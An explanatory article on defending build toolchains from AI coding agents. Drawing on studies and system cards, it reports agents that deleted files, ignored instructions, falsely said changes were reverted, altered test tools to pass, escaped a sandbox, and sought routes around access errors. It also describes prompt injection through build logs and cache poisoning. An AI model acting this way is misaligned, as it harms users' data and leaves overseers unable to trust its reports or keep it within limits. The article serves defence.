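# Protecting compilers, package managers and build toolchains from autonomous coding agents

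## What a build toolchain is and how a coding agent can change it

People write software as source code, which is text that other people can read and review. Computers mostly run files that other programs, called the toolchain, make from that text. These files can be executable programs, packages, or container images (programs bundled with everything they need to run). The toolchain includes the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions; the linker, which joins the translated pieces into one file; and the package manager, which fetches code that other people wrote. It also includes the libraries, scripts and settings that these programs use. The finished file is called an artifact, and one run from source code to artifact is called a build.

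A coding agent is an AI model that edits files and runs commands over many steps to finish a programming task. *YUL* (2026), a paper on supply-chain security for coding agents, describes them as a language model plus a harness, an ordinary program that runs the model in a loop until the task is complete. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. An agent needs the toolchain because it has to build code before it can test it. But on most development machines, an account that can use the toolchain can also change large parts of it.

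### One project, from source to artifact

Take a small JavaScript web service that resizes photographs. Its developers wrote a few hundred lines of code and rely on other people's packages for the rest. One of those packages contains C++ code, so the build needs a compiler. The package manager, npm, downloads packages from a registry, a public service that distributes them. The registry is also called npm; Python's is PyPI.

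The build starts from two files in the project folder. The first, `package.json`, lists the packages the project depends on directly. The second, the lockfile `package-lock.json`, fixes the exact version of every package, including the packages those packages need. According to npm's *package-lock.json* manual page, each entry holds the package's version, its download address, a flag if it runs code at installation, and a hash. A hash is a short string computed from a file's content. Changing a single byte gives a different hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash, so a program can recognise the right file by its hash alone.

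npm rewrites the lockfile whenever it changes the set of installed packages. Developers commit it to the repository, the shared store of the project's source, and later installs on every machine follow it. The hash is therefore only as good as the lockfile. Whoever edits an entry can put in another version together with that version's hash, and the check will pass.

Next, npm downloads the packages into a cache folder in the user's home directory, verifying them both when it stores them and when it retrieves them. Many organisations also run a package mirror, which is their own server that fetches packages from registries and stores copies. A setting outside the lockfile determines which server npm contacts, because npm treats the address `registry.npmjs.org` in a lockfile as standing for whatever registry the user has configured. npm can still use the hash to detect a substituted file if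 the package is already in the lockfile, but when someone adds a new package, the hash comes from the same server as the file, so checking it gives very little protection against substitution.

npm then unpacks everything into a folder called `node_modules`. The tests, the build scripts and the finished service all load code from there, and at this point the checking gets thin. To save time, npm keeps a second, hidden lockfile inside `node_modules` and reads that in place of the whole folder, as long as it is at least as recent as every package folder. The manual page is frank about the gap. If someone edits a file deeper inside a package, the modification time of the package folder stays the same, and npm does not notice. The command `npm ci`, which npm provides for automated builds, avoids this by deleting `node_modules` and installing again. It also stops with an error if the lockfile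 and `package.json` disagree, and it never writes to either.

Some npm packages include an install script, which runs when the package is installed. The script has the permissions of the account that started npm, so it can change any file that account can, including files outside the project. For most of its history, npm ran these scripts automatically. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that the new version would skip them unless the project had approved the package. Stéphane Robert dates the release of npm 12 to 8 July 2026, based on the registry's timestamps. The approvals are stored in `package.json`, a project file that an agent can usually edit.

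The photo package needs such an approval, because npm counts compiling C++ code as an install script. A tool called node-gyp writes build instructions into the package's `build` folder, calls the compiler, and leaves the compiled file in `build/Release`. The service later loads that file as it stands. (Some authors compile in advance and let users download the result, as Node.js explains in its guide to such packages. The toolchain that matters is then the author's.)

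The shell finds a compiler by searching the folders listed in a setting called `PATH`, in order, for a program with the right name. The manual for Ccache, a tool that speeds up C and C++ builds, suggests putting a link to Ccache in a folder that comes before the real compiler's and naming the link `gcc`, after a common compiler. Ccache then receives the calls meant for that compiler. This use is legitimate, but the same method can make a build use a different compiler without changing the original file on disk.

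Ccache keeps a build cache, which stores the results of earlier work for later builds to reuse. When the same compilation comes up again, ccache returns the stored output without running the compiler. This makes cache poisoning possible, where false content is placed in a cache so that another build uses it. Ccache considers the compiler's identity when deciding whether two compilations are the same, but by default it checks only the compiler file's size and modification time. An optional setting makes it hash the compiler's content, which the manual calls "very slightly slower".

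All of this can happen on a laptop, but the version that users receive more often comes from a continuous integration (CI) server, which fetches the repository after each change, then builds and tests it automatically. The service that runs these builds and records what they did is called the build platform. It may digitally sign the artifact, using a secret key to compute a signature from the file. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file has not changed since it was signed. The signature proves which key signed the file, but it is just as valid if a tampered compiler produced that file. The build platform can also sign a provenance attestation, a statement of where, how and from what source it built the artifact.

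When a CI server starts each build on a clean machine, most changes made on the laptop don't reach the build. The build still uses the lockfile and `package.json`, because they are in the repository, and any cache that the team keeps between runs. npm's sample CI configuration keeps such a cache to speed up installs.

### What an agent gets with a shell

A shell is the program that runs typed commands, and an agent with a shell runs commands as the user who started it. According to Anthropic's security documentation, Claude Code in Manual mode asks before its file-editing tools write outside the project folder, but a shell command that the user approves "can still write anywhere your user account can".

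How much of the toolchain a coding agent can change depends on where the tools are installed and which account the agent runs under. On an ordinary Linux machine, the system compiler belongs to the administrator, and a normal account cannot overwrite it. But many developers install compilers and language versions in their home directories, where their own account can overwrite them, and containers often run everything as administrator. Even an agent that cannot overwrite the compiler can still change the user's `PATH` and the startup files that set it.

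The agent also gets access to the account's credentials. A developer's home directory often holds tokens for pushing to repositories, publishing packages and reaching cloud services. An agent that can read a publishing token can affect users without touching the compiler, by uploading a package directly. Its commands can also download programs over the network and run them. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* page states that code an agent generates can reach the files, credentials and network available to its environment.

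A sandbox narrows this by limiting which files, programs and networks a process can reach. Anthropic leaves Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands off until the user or an administrator turns it on. Codex, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, starts with network access off and a sandbox that typically confines it to the current workspace. Codex's defaults protect the compiler much better, but they protect the photo service less, because `package.json`, the lockfile, `node_modules` and the compiled file are all inside the workspace.

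How often a person checks what the agent does also matters. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts coding tools into six levels of autonomy, L0 to L5. At L3 the agent begins to run commands and install packages, so a mistake can reach the developer's machine or a build server. At L4 the person stops approving steps and reviews only the result, such as a pull request. A pull request shows the proposed changes to files in the repository, but not what the agent did to the machine while making them.

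### Accidents, shortcuts and outsiders

An agent can damage a toolchain by accident. Suppose a developer asks it to free some disk space, and its delete command matches too many files and removes part of a shared image library. The next build finds an older copy elsewhere on the machine and succeeds without an error, so the service being built now contains a version that its developers thought they had stopped using.

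An agent can also change a tool on purpose to complete a task. Suppose a developer asks it to make a failing test pass, and the fault is in someone else's package. The agent edits the faulty line in `node_modules`, and the test passes. Most projects keep `node_modules` out of the repository, so the reviewer never sees the edit, and npm may not detect it either because of the modification-time gap. The installed package no longer matches its published version, and everything built on that machine will include the altered package until someone reinstalls it.

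The remaining cause is prompt injection, in which an outsider puts text in material an agent reads to make it follow the outsider's instructions. Jha and colleagues describe how such text in issues, pull requests, build logs or configuration files can lead an agent to add harmful steps while it appears to be fixing a problem. In the photo project, a package could print a message in the build log that the error will go away if npm uses a different registry. An agent sent to repair the build would read the log as part of its job and change the setting.

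Jha and colleagues put manipulated agents and merely unreliable ones into a single class, "compromised agents". That is reasonable for working out what an agent could do to a machine, since the permissions are the same, but it seems too coarse for choosing safeguards. A write-protected folder stops most accidents because the agent has no reason to get past it. An agent with a task to finish may treat the same folder as an obstacle and look for another way to make the build work. An outsider manipulating an agent can study the safeguards beforehand and try to leave no trace, so the defence can't depend on the agent's own account of what it did or on logs that the agent can edit.

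### Why a changed tool is worse than a changed source file

Reviewers read source code, scanners analyse it, and the repository's history records who added each line and when. These safeguards don't cover a change to the compiler or an installed library, so a team can review every line of the photo service, find nothing wrong, and still ship a program that differs from the code they reviewed. SLSA, an industry specification for supply-chain security, describes code analysis as essential but not sufficient, because changes can enter after the scan, at any link between source and package.

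A change to a build tool also affects later builds. A bad compiler affects everything it compiles, including projects that the agent never opened, whereas a bad source file affects the programs that include it. SLSA's example is SolarWinds, where attackers got into the build platform and installed an implant that added malicious behaviour during each build. Correcting the source would not have helped, because the next build would have added the behaviour again. These attackers were people, but the mechanism would be the same for an agent. A compiler can also reinsert a hidden change into each new compiler built with it, which is known as the trusting-trust attack.

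A changed compiler on one laptop, however, stays on that laptop, while a change to source spreads to everyone who pulls the repository. If releases come only from clean CI machines, the changed compiler may never affect a user. The most worrying changes are therefore those to shared components: the image CI machines start from, the mirror, a cache shared by several builds, and the lockfile.

Reading source code can't reveal a changed build tool, so a defender needs something else to compare. One option is a reproducible build, which gives a bit-for-bit identical artifact whenever the source, environment and instructions are the same. A rebuilder, an independent party that builds the published source again and compares or publishes the result, can then reveal a difference that no source reviewer could have seen. This works only if the rebuilder doesn't use the same changed tool. It also detects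 the change only after the damage is done, so most of the protection has to come from controlling write access.

| Asset | Who normally writes to it | Safeguard that protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler and linker | Administrators, or whoever prepares the standard machine image | No write access for the agent's account, and checks of the compiler against its source |
| Libraries | Administrators for system libraries; the package manager for those in the project | Approval of install scripts, and clean reinstalls from the lockfile |
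| Lockfile | The package manager, when a developer adds or updates a package | Human review of every change, and installs that cannot rewrite it |
| Build cache | Earlier builds | Separate caches for agent runs and release builds |
| Package mirror | The mirror's own download process and a few administrators | No write access for agents, and hash checks on what the mirror serves |
| Signing identity (the key or account that signs artifacts) | Administrators of the build platform | Keeping it out of reach of agents and build steps, and checking provenance before release |

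## What coding agents have done to their own working environments

In December 2025, a Mac user asked Claude Code to clean up the packages in an old repository, and the agent deleted most of the user's home directory. Its delete command listed three project folders and then `~/`, the shell's shorthand for the home directory. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, quoted Claude's later diagnosis from the log that it had "accidentally included" the last item. Campfyre's *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac* reproduces the user's post, which includes Claude's list of what such a command deletes, including documents, downloads, the Keychain (where macOS stores passwords) and Claude Code's own credentials. Docker, whose containers can limit this kind of accident, dates the post to 8 December in *Coding Agent Horror Stories*.

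A command like this also removes any compiler installed in the home directory. The owner finds out quickly and can reinstall the tools or restore a backup. Most of the public evidence about agents and their working environments concerns noticeable damage like this. Damage that leaves a compiler running but makes it produce slightly different programs is much harder to notice.

### What users report

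Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, looked for safety failures in GitHub issues, the public bug reports and requests that users file against a project. They collected 16,586 issues from the repositories of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, leaving 789. Three people read those and confirmed 547 failures during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. They rated 176 of these high in severity, meaning that recovery was possible but took a lot of manual work, and 150 critical, meaning that the harm was immediate and irreversible. Together, these 326 incidents make up about 60% of the confirmed failures.

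An incident can fall into several categories, so the counts below overlap.

| Category | Incidents (of 547) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | 221 | Ignoring an explicit instruction from the user |
| Destructive operations | 134 | Permanently deleting data, code or system files without permission |
| Authorization bypass | 100 | Getting past access controls, deny-lists or the limits of a sandbox |
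| Deception | 86 | Claiming to have done something with no evidence of having done it |
| Environment corruption | 24 | Changing the operating system or deployment process so that the machine or CI pipeline stops working |

Environment corruption is the category closest to a damaged toolchain, and it is small. In one case, an agent migrating a service reorganised the workspace without permission and broke dependencies across it. The definition requires the machine or pipeline to stop working, so a changed compiler that still compiles wouldn't count. The reviewers also discarded setup errors when they confirmed the incidents. If an agent had broken a toolchain in an earlier session, the user's later bug report could easily look like a setup error, so the count of 24 may be too low even for damage that users ran into.

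One incident from September 2025 combined several of these failures. A developer told Claude Code to add code to a live project on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs programs on Cloudflare's machines, and not to modify anything already there. The agent changed the project's configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent falsely reported that it had reverted the change. It also added a storage package without checking that the package worked on that service, and the live system crashed. The false report may be the worst part for a defender, because a developer who believed it would have looked for the fault elsewhere. Al Hasan and Biswas use "deception" only to describe how the agent's output appears, and make no claim about intent.

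Agents have also altered test tools to obtain a passing result, which belongs with what the study calls evasive repair (13 incidents).

Bug fixing and setup or configuration together account for over 65% of the incidents. In both, the agent usually has to run the toolchain, and setup work often requires changing it. Severity was rated high or critical for 65.1% of the failures in bug fixing and 68.4% of those in setup or configuration.

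The 547 reported failures don't give a failure rate, because issue trackers don't record the runs that went well. The rate would be about one in 1,800 if people had run the agents a million times, and about one in 180,000 if they had run them a hundred million times. The reports are also a skewed sample. People are more likely to file an issue when they've lost three weeks of work than when an agent has installed a package they didn't need, so the 60% severe share can't be applied to agent failures in general. Claude Code's prominence in the data reflects its popularity and its busy issue tracker, and the tracker wouldn't show failures that companies dealt with internally.

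The paper isn't entirely consistent about this. It reports as a finding that the risk of catastrophic failure "scales directly with environmental autonomy", but warns in its limitations section against reading the task figures as comparative risks. That warning is right, because although agents may do more harm in tasks where they can write more, bug fixing may also simply be what people use them for most.

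### What recorded sessions add

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to giving a rate because it examined complete sessions. It used public logs of 20,574 coding-agent sessions from 1,639 repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. A language model searched each session for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. A second pass removed almost half of the candidates because the logs didn't support them, leaving 16,118 episodes.

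These episodes look far milder than the incidents in the GitHub issues. In 90.5% of them, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8.44% involved easily reversed damage, such as a broken build. Only 11 episodes, or about one for every 1,900 sessions, did damage that was hard to reverse. In the issue study, more than a quarter of incidents were critical. The two results are compatible because the issue study sampled failures that were bad enough to report, while this one included every complaint in a working day.

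Damage to the working environment was rare even among the episodes that damaged something. Tang and colleagues found that 75.8% of the damage affected code or the current task, while 2.11%, or about 29 episodes in the whole collection, affected the environment or its configuration. In one of the 11 hard-to-reverse cases, an agent downgraded core packages in an environment for fine-tuning (further training an existing AI model). This changed the toolchain, because programs in that environment would then run against different library versions from the ones their developers had chosen. The paper doesn't explain why the downgrade was hard to undo, though a missing record of the earlier versions would be enough to make it so.

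The model that labelled the episodes agreed with the human experts on severity only 64% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so a count as small as 11 could easily be wrong by several. More importantly, the data include an episode only if the developer objected in the conversation, so a session in which an agent changed a library and nobody noticed looks like a success.

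The kind of damage also seems to depend on where the agent runs. In command-line sessions, 31% of the damage was to the state of the project, such as work committed to the wrong branch, compared with 13% in sessions inside a code editor. Command-line agents tend to get broader tasks and work longer without a person looking, so the difference may reflect the work more than the software. Misalignment per user message fell over the period, but violations of explicit instructions and false reports made up a growing share of what remained. These are the failures that matter most to someone whose only protection for the compiler is an instruction to leave it alone.

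### A benchmark for unnecessary changes

A test that examines every action can reveal what an agent did unnoticed, which complaints can't. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built about 7,400 tasks from 115 real repositories. In some, an agent has to write a function, and in others it has to move or delete a file. In the "system interaction" tasks, it only has to run or test an existing function. The benchmark checks for 11 kinds of misbehaviour, whether or not the agent completed the task.

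One of these is a violation of environment integrity, which the paper defines as unnecessary changes to the execution environment, such as installing a package that the task didn't need or changing a system setting. A language model, Gemini-3-Flash, checks the log of each run for violations. Do and colleagues compared its results with those of three human annotators on 200 runs and found 92.5% agreement.

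That agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Across all the agents and task types in the main results, the average violation rate is about 8%. If the 200 runs had a similar mix, a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the annotators about as often. The paper's headline figure, that agents silently compromised the environment in 53% of cases, therefore needs some care. It comes from a single combination, the open-source agent OpenHands running Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash on system-interaction tasks. The other agents had much lower rates on the same tasks:

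| Agent | GPT-5 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 16.5% | 53.0% | 3.5% | not tested |
| smolagents | 2.5% | 11.0% | 3.5% | not tested |
| Agno | 0.5% | 5.0% | 2.5% | not tested |
| Claude Code | not tested | not tested | not tested | 28.0% |

On the other kinds of task, no combination exceeded 15.5%. All four models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a current agent would do this.

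The same Gemini model made unnecessary changes in 53% of tasks in OpenHands and 5% in Agno, so the program around the model has a large effect. Do and colleagues trace much of OpenHands' trouble to a file tool that combines reading and writing, so the agent can write even when the task only requires it to read. Agno also failed at least 83% of these tasks, and an agent that gets little done has fewer occasions to install anything, so its low rate is not a reason to recommend it. Claude Code failed 0.5% of the tasks and made unnecessary changes in 28%.

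Violations in this benchmark are also much less serious than a broken toolchain. Typical examples are installing dependencies and running `git checkout`, which can switch branches or restore older versions of files. The benchmark counts an unneeded package install the same way wherever it happens, although the possible harm depends on the environment. In a disposable container the install does no lasting harm, but on a developer's laptop it can replace a library that other projects use, and it may run an install script.

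Do and colleagues also tested a remedy called CODE-KIT, which gives the agent written guidelines and narrow tools, such as one that can edit only a single function. A separate model picks the guidelines and tools that suit each task. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, CODE-KIT cut the average over all 11 kinds of misbehaviour by 52% for smolagents and 32% for OpenHands, and both agents completed more tasks.

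Environment integrity improved less evenly. Averaged over the three types of task, OpenHands' violation rate fell from 26.2% to 16.4%, while smolagents' rose slightly, from 6.5% to 7.4%. Do and colleagues attribute the remaining violations in OpenHands to the ordinary file editor and shell, which were still available and let the agent bypass the narrow tools. Progent, an existing system that blocks forbidden actions while the agent runs, had lower violation rates, at 12.2% for OpenHands and 2.5% for smolagents. Do and colleagues caution that these figures aren't directly comparable because Progent enforces hard limits, but enforcement is what someone protecting a compiler needs. Written rules alone gave unreliable results, lowering OpenHands' rate to 17.6% but raising smolagents' to 8.3%.

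### What the developers measured

AI companies release each major model with a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and known risks. Recent cards cover newer models than the benchmark does and include some measurements of destructive behaviour, though few of these measurements concern toolchains.

In the card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported a test in which it placed a user's changes and data in the working environment and checked whether the model overwrote them. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 out of 1 for leaving them alone. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the next generation, scored 0.83, and Luna, the smallest, scored 0.73. GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 0.44 for completing the task while leaving the user's work intact. The test is deliberately difficult, so these scores don't measure how often the models overwrite users' work in ordinary sessions.

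OpenAI also simulated how Sol would behave in the company's own coding work. It had each model continue real internal sessions from their early stages, using simulated tools, and a monitor graded the results. Sol took actions at the second-highest severity level, which covers actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, more often than GPT-5.5, although the absolute rate was low. In one case from actual internal use, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it substituted three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work may have been lost.

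OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the next model, Astra, had a destructive action rate of 0.0% on browser and computer-use tasks in simulated workplaces, compared with 2.9% for Sol. Both scored 0.0% when they were also instructed to ask for confirmation before risky actions. These tasks involved email, messaging and project software, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would behave when using a compiler. The coding evidence comes from a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks, in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags at the two highest severity levels. OpenAI adds that Astra still sometimes uses privileged access without clear approval, or gives automated jobs broader permissions than they need. Excess permissions can matter a good deal on a build server because they remain after the agent has finished.

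In another test in the same card, the model met an access error or similar warning mid-task, and the evaluators recorded whether it looked for another way to do what the warning forbade. Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the outside controls that would probably have stopped many of the attempts. Even so, an agent that is refused a write will clearly sometimes look for another way to make the change, so routes around a protected compiler, such as `PATH`, need protecting too.

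Anthropic's published results are harder to compare because they come mostly from monitoring and general assessments. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that the model still sometimes takes "reckless or destructive actions" to achieve a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internal workings indicates that the model is aware it is crossing a line when it does so. For Mythos 5.1, in September, Anthropic reported violations in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. These violations served the user's task rather than a separate goal of the model's own, and the monitoring found no overtly malicious actions. In an external test, however, the model exploited a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated that incident low in severity, but the same kind of flaw could be serious if it let the model write to files outside the sandbox.

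All these figures come from companies assessing their own products with tests they designed. OpenAI warns that a test with no failures doesn't establish that a model will be reliable elsewhere, and that models sometimes reason about being evaluated. Still, in both these results and the user reports, most of the harm comes from an agent trying too hard to finish its task.

### Which damage is real and which is only feared

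Damage from deletion is well documented, with 134 incidents in one study and similar cases in a developer's own records. Unrequested changes to code and settings, and false reports about them, are at least as well documented. In tests, agents commonly install unnecessary packages, at least with 2025 models, but nobody has measured how often these installs cause trouble later.

There is little published evidence of agents damaging the toolchain itself. The 24 incidents of environment corruption and the 29 or so episodes of environment damage show that it happens, but the published descriptions rarely identify the tool that broke. The package downgrade is the clearest case in either study, and neither study describes an agent breaking a compiler, an interpreter or a package manager. Some problems that worry researchers also rarely appear in user reports. Six papers in Al Hasan and Biswas's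 survey studied agents that import packages which don't exist, yet the 547 incidents include only one example. Other parts of the build system have already been involved in real incidents, including the OpenAI package-mirror incident and the compromises of Cline, a coding agent, and TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries.

None of these studies, system cards or incident reports shows an agent planting a lasting change in a compiler. The most relevant measurement is probably OpenAI's highest severity level, which it reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI had not observed Sol taking any such action, and only artificial tests of the monitor had ever triggered that level.

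This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Users can't complain about a change they don't know about, and the benchmark judged environment changes from logs, without rebuilding any software to see whether the output differed. An agent could also change a compiler permanently without planning to, by replacing it to get past an error, reporting that the build was fixed, and leaving the replacement in place for every project on the machine. The argument for checking compilers therefore rests on how much harm one bad compiler could do. Write limits and backups are easier to justify because people have already lost files.

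## Limiting what an agent can write

In one publicly reported failure, an agent tried to fix a missing header, a file of declarations that C code needs to compile, and removed the entire toolchain. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 reports of agents misusing files, of which 207 described confirmed harm or a working attack. In 42% of those 207, the harm extended beyond the project folder. Limiting writes to the project folder would have stopped much of that harm, but not the harm to files inside the project, which the agent was supposed to be able to edit.

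The options below run roughly from weakest to strongest, and a team can combine them.

### Permission prompts

A permission prompt shows the user a command and waits for approval. It needs no setup, and in principle it protects the whole toolchain, because the user can refuse any command that would touch the compiler. But according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so that figure doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than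 usual.

Even a careful user can't see a command's effects before approving it. Approving `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, permits whatever that script contains. Rules that block commands by name have the same weakness, since an agent that can't use `rm` can delete the same file from Python. Zhong and colleagues found this kind of failure in 52 reports.

For many subscribers, Claude Code now replaces most permission prompts with "auto mode", in which a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. It did slightly worse on the real cases in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, where it missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had overstepped. Auto mode also lets the agent edit files inside the project without the classifier's review, because version control will show the changes. But version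 control usually won't show changes in `node_modules`, so an edit to an installed package could go unnoticed.

### A separate user account

An administrator can give the agent its own account and its own copy of the repository. The operating system then blocks the agent from writing to the system compiler or to the tools and startup files in the developer's home directory. The main drawback is inconvenience, because the developer and the agent have to exchange work through the repository, and the agent needs its own credentials.

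Giving the agent a restricted account often fails when it has to install something. The system package manager requires administrator rights, so somebody lets the account use `sudo`, which grants them, and the account then restricts very little. Even without `sudo`, the agent can put a compiler in a directory under its own home directory and list that directory first on its `PATH`, and the compiler will still be there for the next task.

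Giving the agent a separate account is useful even with a sandbox, because the account's permissions still apply when the sandbox is off. According to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*, a Copilot command that leaves the sandbox runs under the user's normal account and can't reach anything the operating system already blocks. If that account was set up for the agent with few permissions, much of the toolchain is still protected.

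### A sandbox on the developer's machine

In a sandbox, the operating system checks each write while a command runs, and the same limits apply to every program the command starts. Deleting a file from Python is then no easier than deleting it with `rm`. (CODE-KIT's narrow editing tools lacked this backing.)

The main coding agents have quite different defaults. The table below is based on the vendors' documentation, including Cursor's *Run Modes*, Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* and an article by Zed, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent.

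| Agent | Sandbox by default | Where sandboxed commands can write | Network inside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off | Working folder, a temporary folder, and folders the user adds | No domains until the user or classifier approves them |
| Codex | On | Workspace and temporary folders, except `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` | Off |
| Cursor | On for commands that can run in it | Workspace and temporary folders, except protected settings such as `.git/hooks` | A built-in list of package registries and developer sites |
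| GitHub Copilot | Off in the app; the user enables it in the command-line version | Working folder; in the command-line version also `.git` and shared build caches | Internet access on |
| Gemini CLI | Off | Restricted by the default macOS profile | On |
| Zed | On | Project folders, except `.git` | Off |

All of these protect a compiler outside the project, once the sandbox is on. Copilot's access to shared build caches is the most worrying default for a toolchain, because it could allow cache poisoning. Cursor also has a shared-cache option, but its *sandbox.json reference* lists it as off by default. Cursor's network list includes npm's registry and matches only the domain, so a command that can download packages could also upload one if it found a publishing token.

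The main drawback is that legitimate work breaks. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox didn't suit the job, including cases where it blocked builds and test suites. When a command fails in the sandbox, many agents offer to rerun it without the sandbox, and users who see this offer often enough tend to turn the sandbox off.

Anyone relying on Claude Code's sandbox should check two settings. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule that approves a command in advance also approves retrying it outside the sandbox. A developer who wrote such a rule for npm to avoid prompts may therefore have let npm's install scripts run with the full permissions of the developer's account. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false prevents these retries. By default, Claude Code also continues without a sandbox if the sandbox can't start, but `failIfUnavailable` makes it exit instead.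 Copilot's app handles this case more safely by refusing to run the command.

Some changes made inside a sandbox take effect outside it. Git can run programs named in a repository's settings. Zed warns that this may happen when the developer next uses Git in an ordinary terminal, or even when the terminal displays its prompt, so several agents protect parts of `.git`. They can't protect the project's build scripts in the same way, because the task often involves editing them. It's safer to run the project's builds and tests inside a sandbox as well, at least until someone has reviewed the changes.

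Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's file-editing tools and the helper programs it starts run outside the sandbox, so Anthropic considers the sandbox insufficient on its own for fully unattended work.

### Disposable containers and virtual machines

A container gives the agent its own files, including its own compiler, and shares the host's kernel. It starts from an image that doesn't change. *Nix* (Zwinger, 2026), a thesis on software deployment, explains that every container made from one image begins with identical files. If an agent replaces the compiler, deleting the container and starting a new one from the same image restores the original.

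Somebody has to maintain a container's image and decide which host folders and credentials the container can access. Containers most often fail because of those decisions, or because people keep one container for weeks. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs without its sandbox inside a development container, a malicious project can steal anything available in the container, including Codex's own credentials.

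Unlike a container, a virtual machine has its own kernel, so exploiting a flaw in the container system or that kernel does not give an agent direct access to the host. A virtual machine uses more memory than a container and often starts more slowly. Anthropic describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation among its options.

Running an agent in a virtual machine protects later builds only if somebody deletes the machine afterwards. Docker's *Default security posture* describes Docker Sandboxes, which give each agent its own virtual machine. The agent has `sudo` inside and can install any software, which survives a stop and restart and is deleted only when the sandbox is removed. With the usual command, the agent can also write to the developer's project folder, including build scripts and Git hooks. A team that wants a fresh machine for every run has to remove the old one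 each time and treat the returned project files as untrusted.

People and AI models have both found ways out of sandboxes, so the later checks on packages, builds and compilers remain necessary.

### Making the toolchain read-only

Most coding tasks don't require the agent to change the compiler, so a team can make the compiler, linker and system libraries read-only and let the agent write only to the project and a temporary folder. The startup files that set the `PATH`, and every folder on it, also have to be read-only.

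Teams using Codex can set many of these limits with permission profiles, which are still in beta. An example profile in OpenAI's *Permissions* lets commands read the system files that common developer tools need and write to the project. It keeps `.devcontainer`, the folder that describes the development container, read-only. Narrower rules override broader ones, so a team could also protect its build settings inside an otherwise writable project.

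Installed packages are harder to protect, because the package manager has to write them. A team can install them before the agent starts. Codex's cloud service has a setup phase with network access for installing dependencies, after which the agent works offline by default. The service removes the secrets used in setup before the agent starts. A team running its own containers could also make `node_modules` read-only after setup, although some build tools keep caches there and would need another place to write.

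Some things will have to stay writable, so the remaining step is to throw away the environment after each run and rebuild it from a fixed description. Repairing it in place is less reliable. Zwinger gives the example of Ansible, a tool that changes machines to match a written configuration. If an administrator deletes a package from the configuration, Ansible leaves it installed, because it only carries out the steps in the file. It would likewise leave behind a compiler that an agent had added, while a rebuilt container wouldn't contain it.

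The description must also name exact versions, preferably with hashes. If it just asks for "gcc", rebuilds in March and June can end up with different compilers even if nobody changed the file.

### How Nix keeps versions apart

Most package managers install a new version over the old one. Nix, a package manager that grew out of research Eelco Dolstra began in 2002, puts every version in its own folder. A compiler might be in `/nix/store/<hash>-gcc-14.2.0`, where Nix calculates the hash from everything that goes into building it:

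- the hash of the source code;
- the build script and its settings;
- the type of machine;
- the store paths of all the tools and libraries that the build uses.

Nix store paths contain hashes of their inputs, so changing any input produces a new path for everything that depends on it. If somebody alters a compiler flag, Nix builds into a new folder and leaves the old one alone. A project's environment is then mainly a `PATH` that points to particular folders, so two projects can use different compilers on one machine without interfering.

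In Nix's usual multi-user installation, only a background service with administrator rights can write to the store. An agent can ask the service to build something, but can't edit the result. In a single-user installation, the developer's account owns the store, so an agent running under that account could make a file writable and change it.

The hash in a Nix path identifies the inputs used to build a compiler, so it doesn't change if someone edits the finished compiler. Nix keeps a separate hash of each folder's contents, which an administrator can use to check for edits. Rebuilding from the same inputs usually produces identical files. Most users download finished tools from a server, so they have to trust whoever built them there. Nix helps limit writes because an ordinary upgrade never has to overwrite a compiler that other projects use.

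### An agent that needs a newer compiler

Suppose an update to the photo service's image library uses a C++ feature that the installed compiler, GCC 12, doesn't support. The build fails, and the agent correctly concludes that the build needs GCC 14.

An agent with administrator rights can get a failing build to pass by installing GCC 14 with the system package manager and making it the default. But every other project on that machine then uses GCC 14 too, and nothing in the repository records the change. If the CI server still has GCC 12, the same code fails there, and the agent may try to upgrade the server in the same way. If something goes wrong later, somebody has to work out which version was there before.

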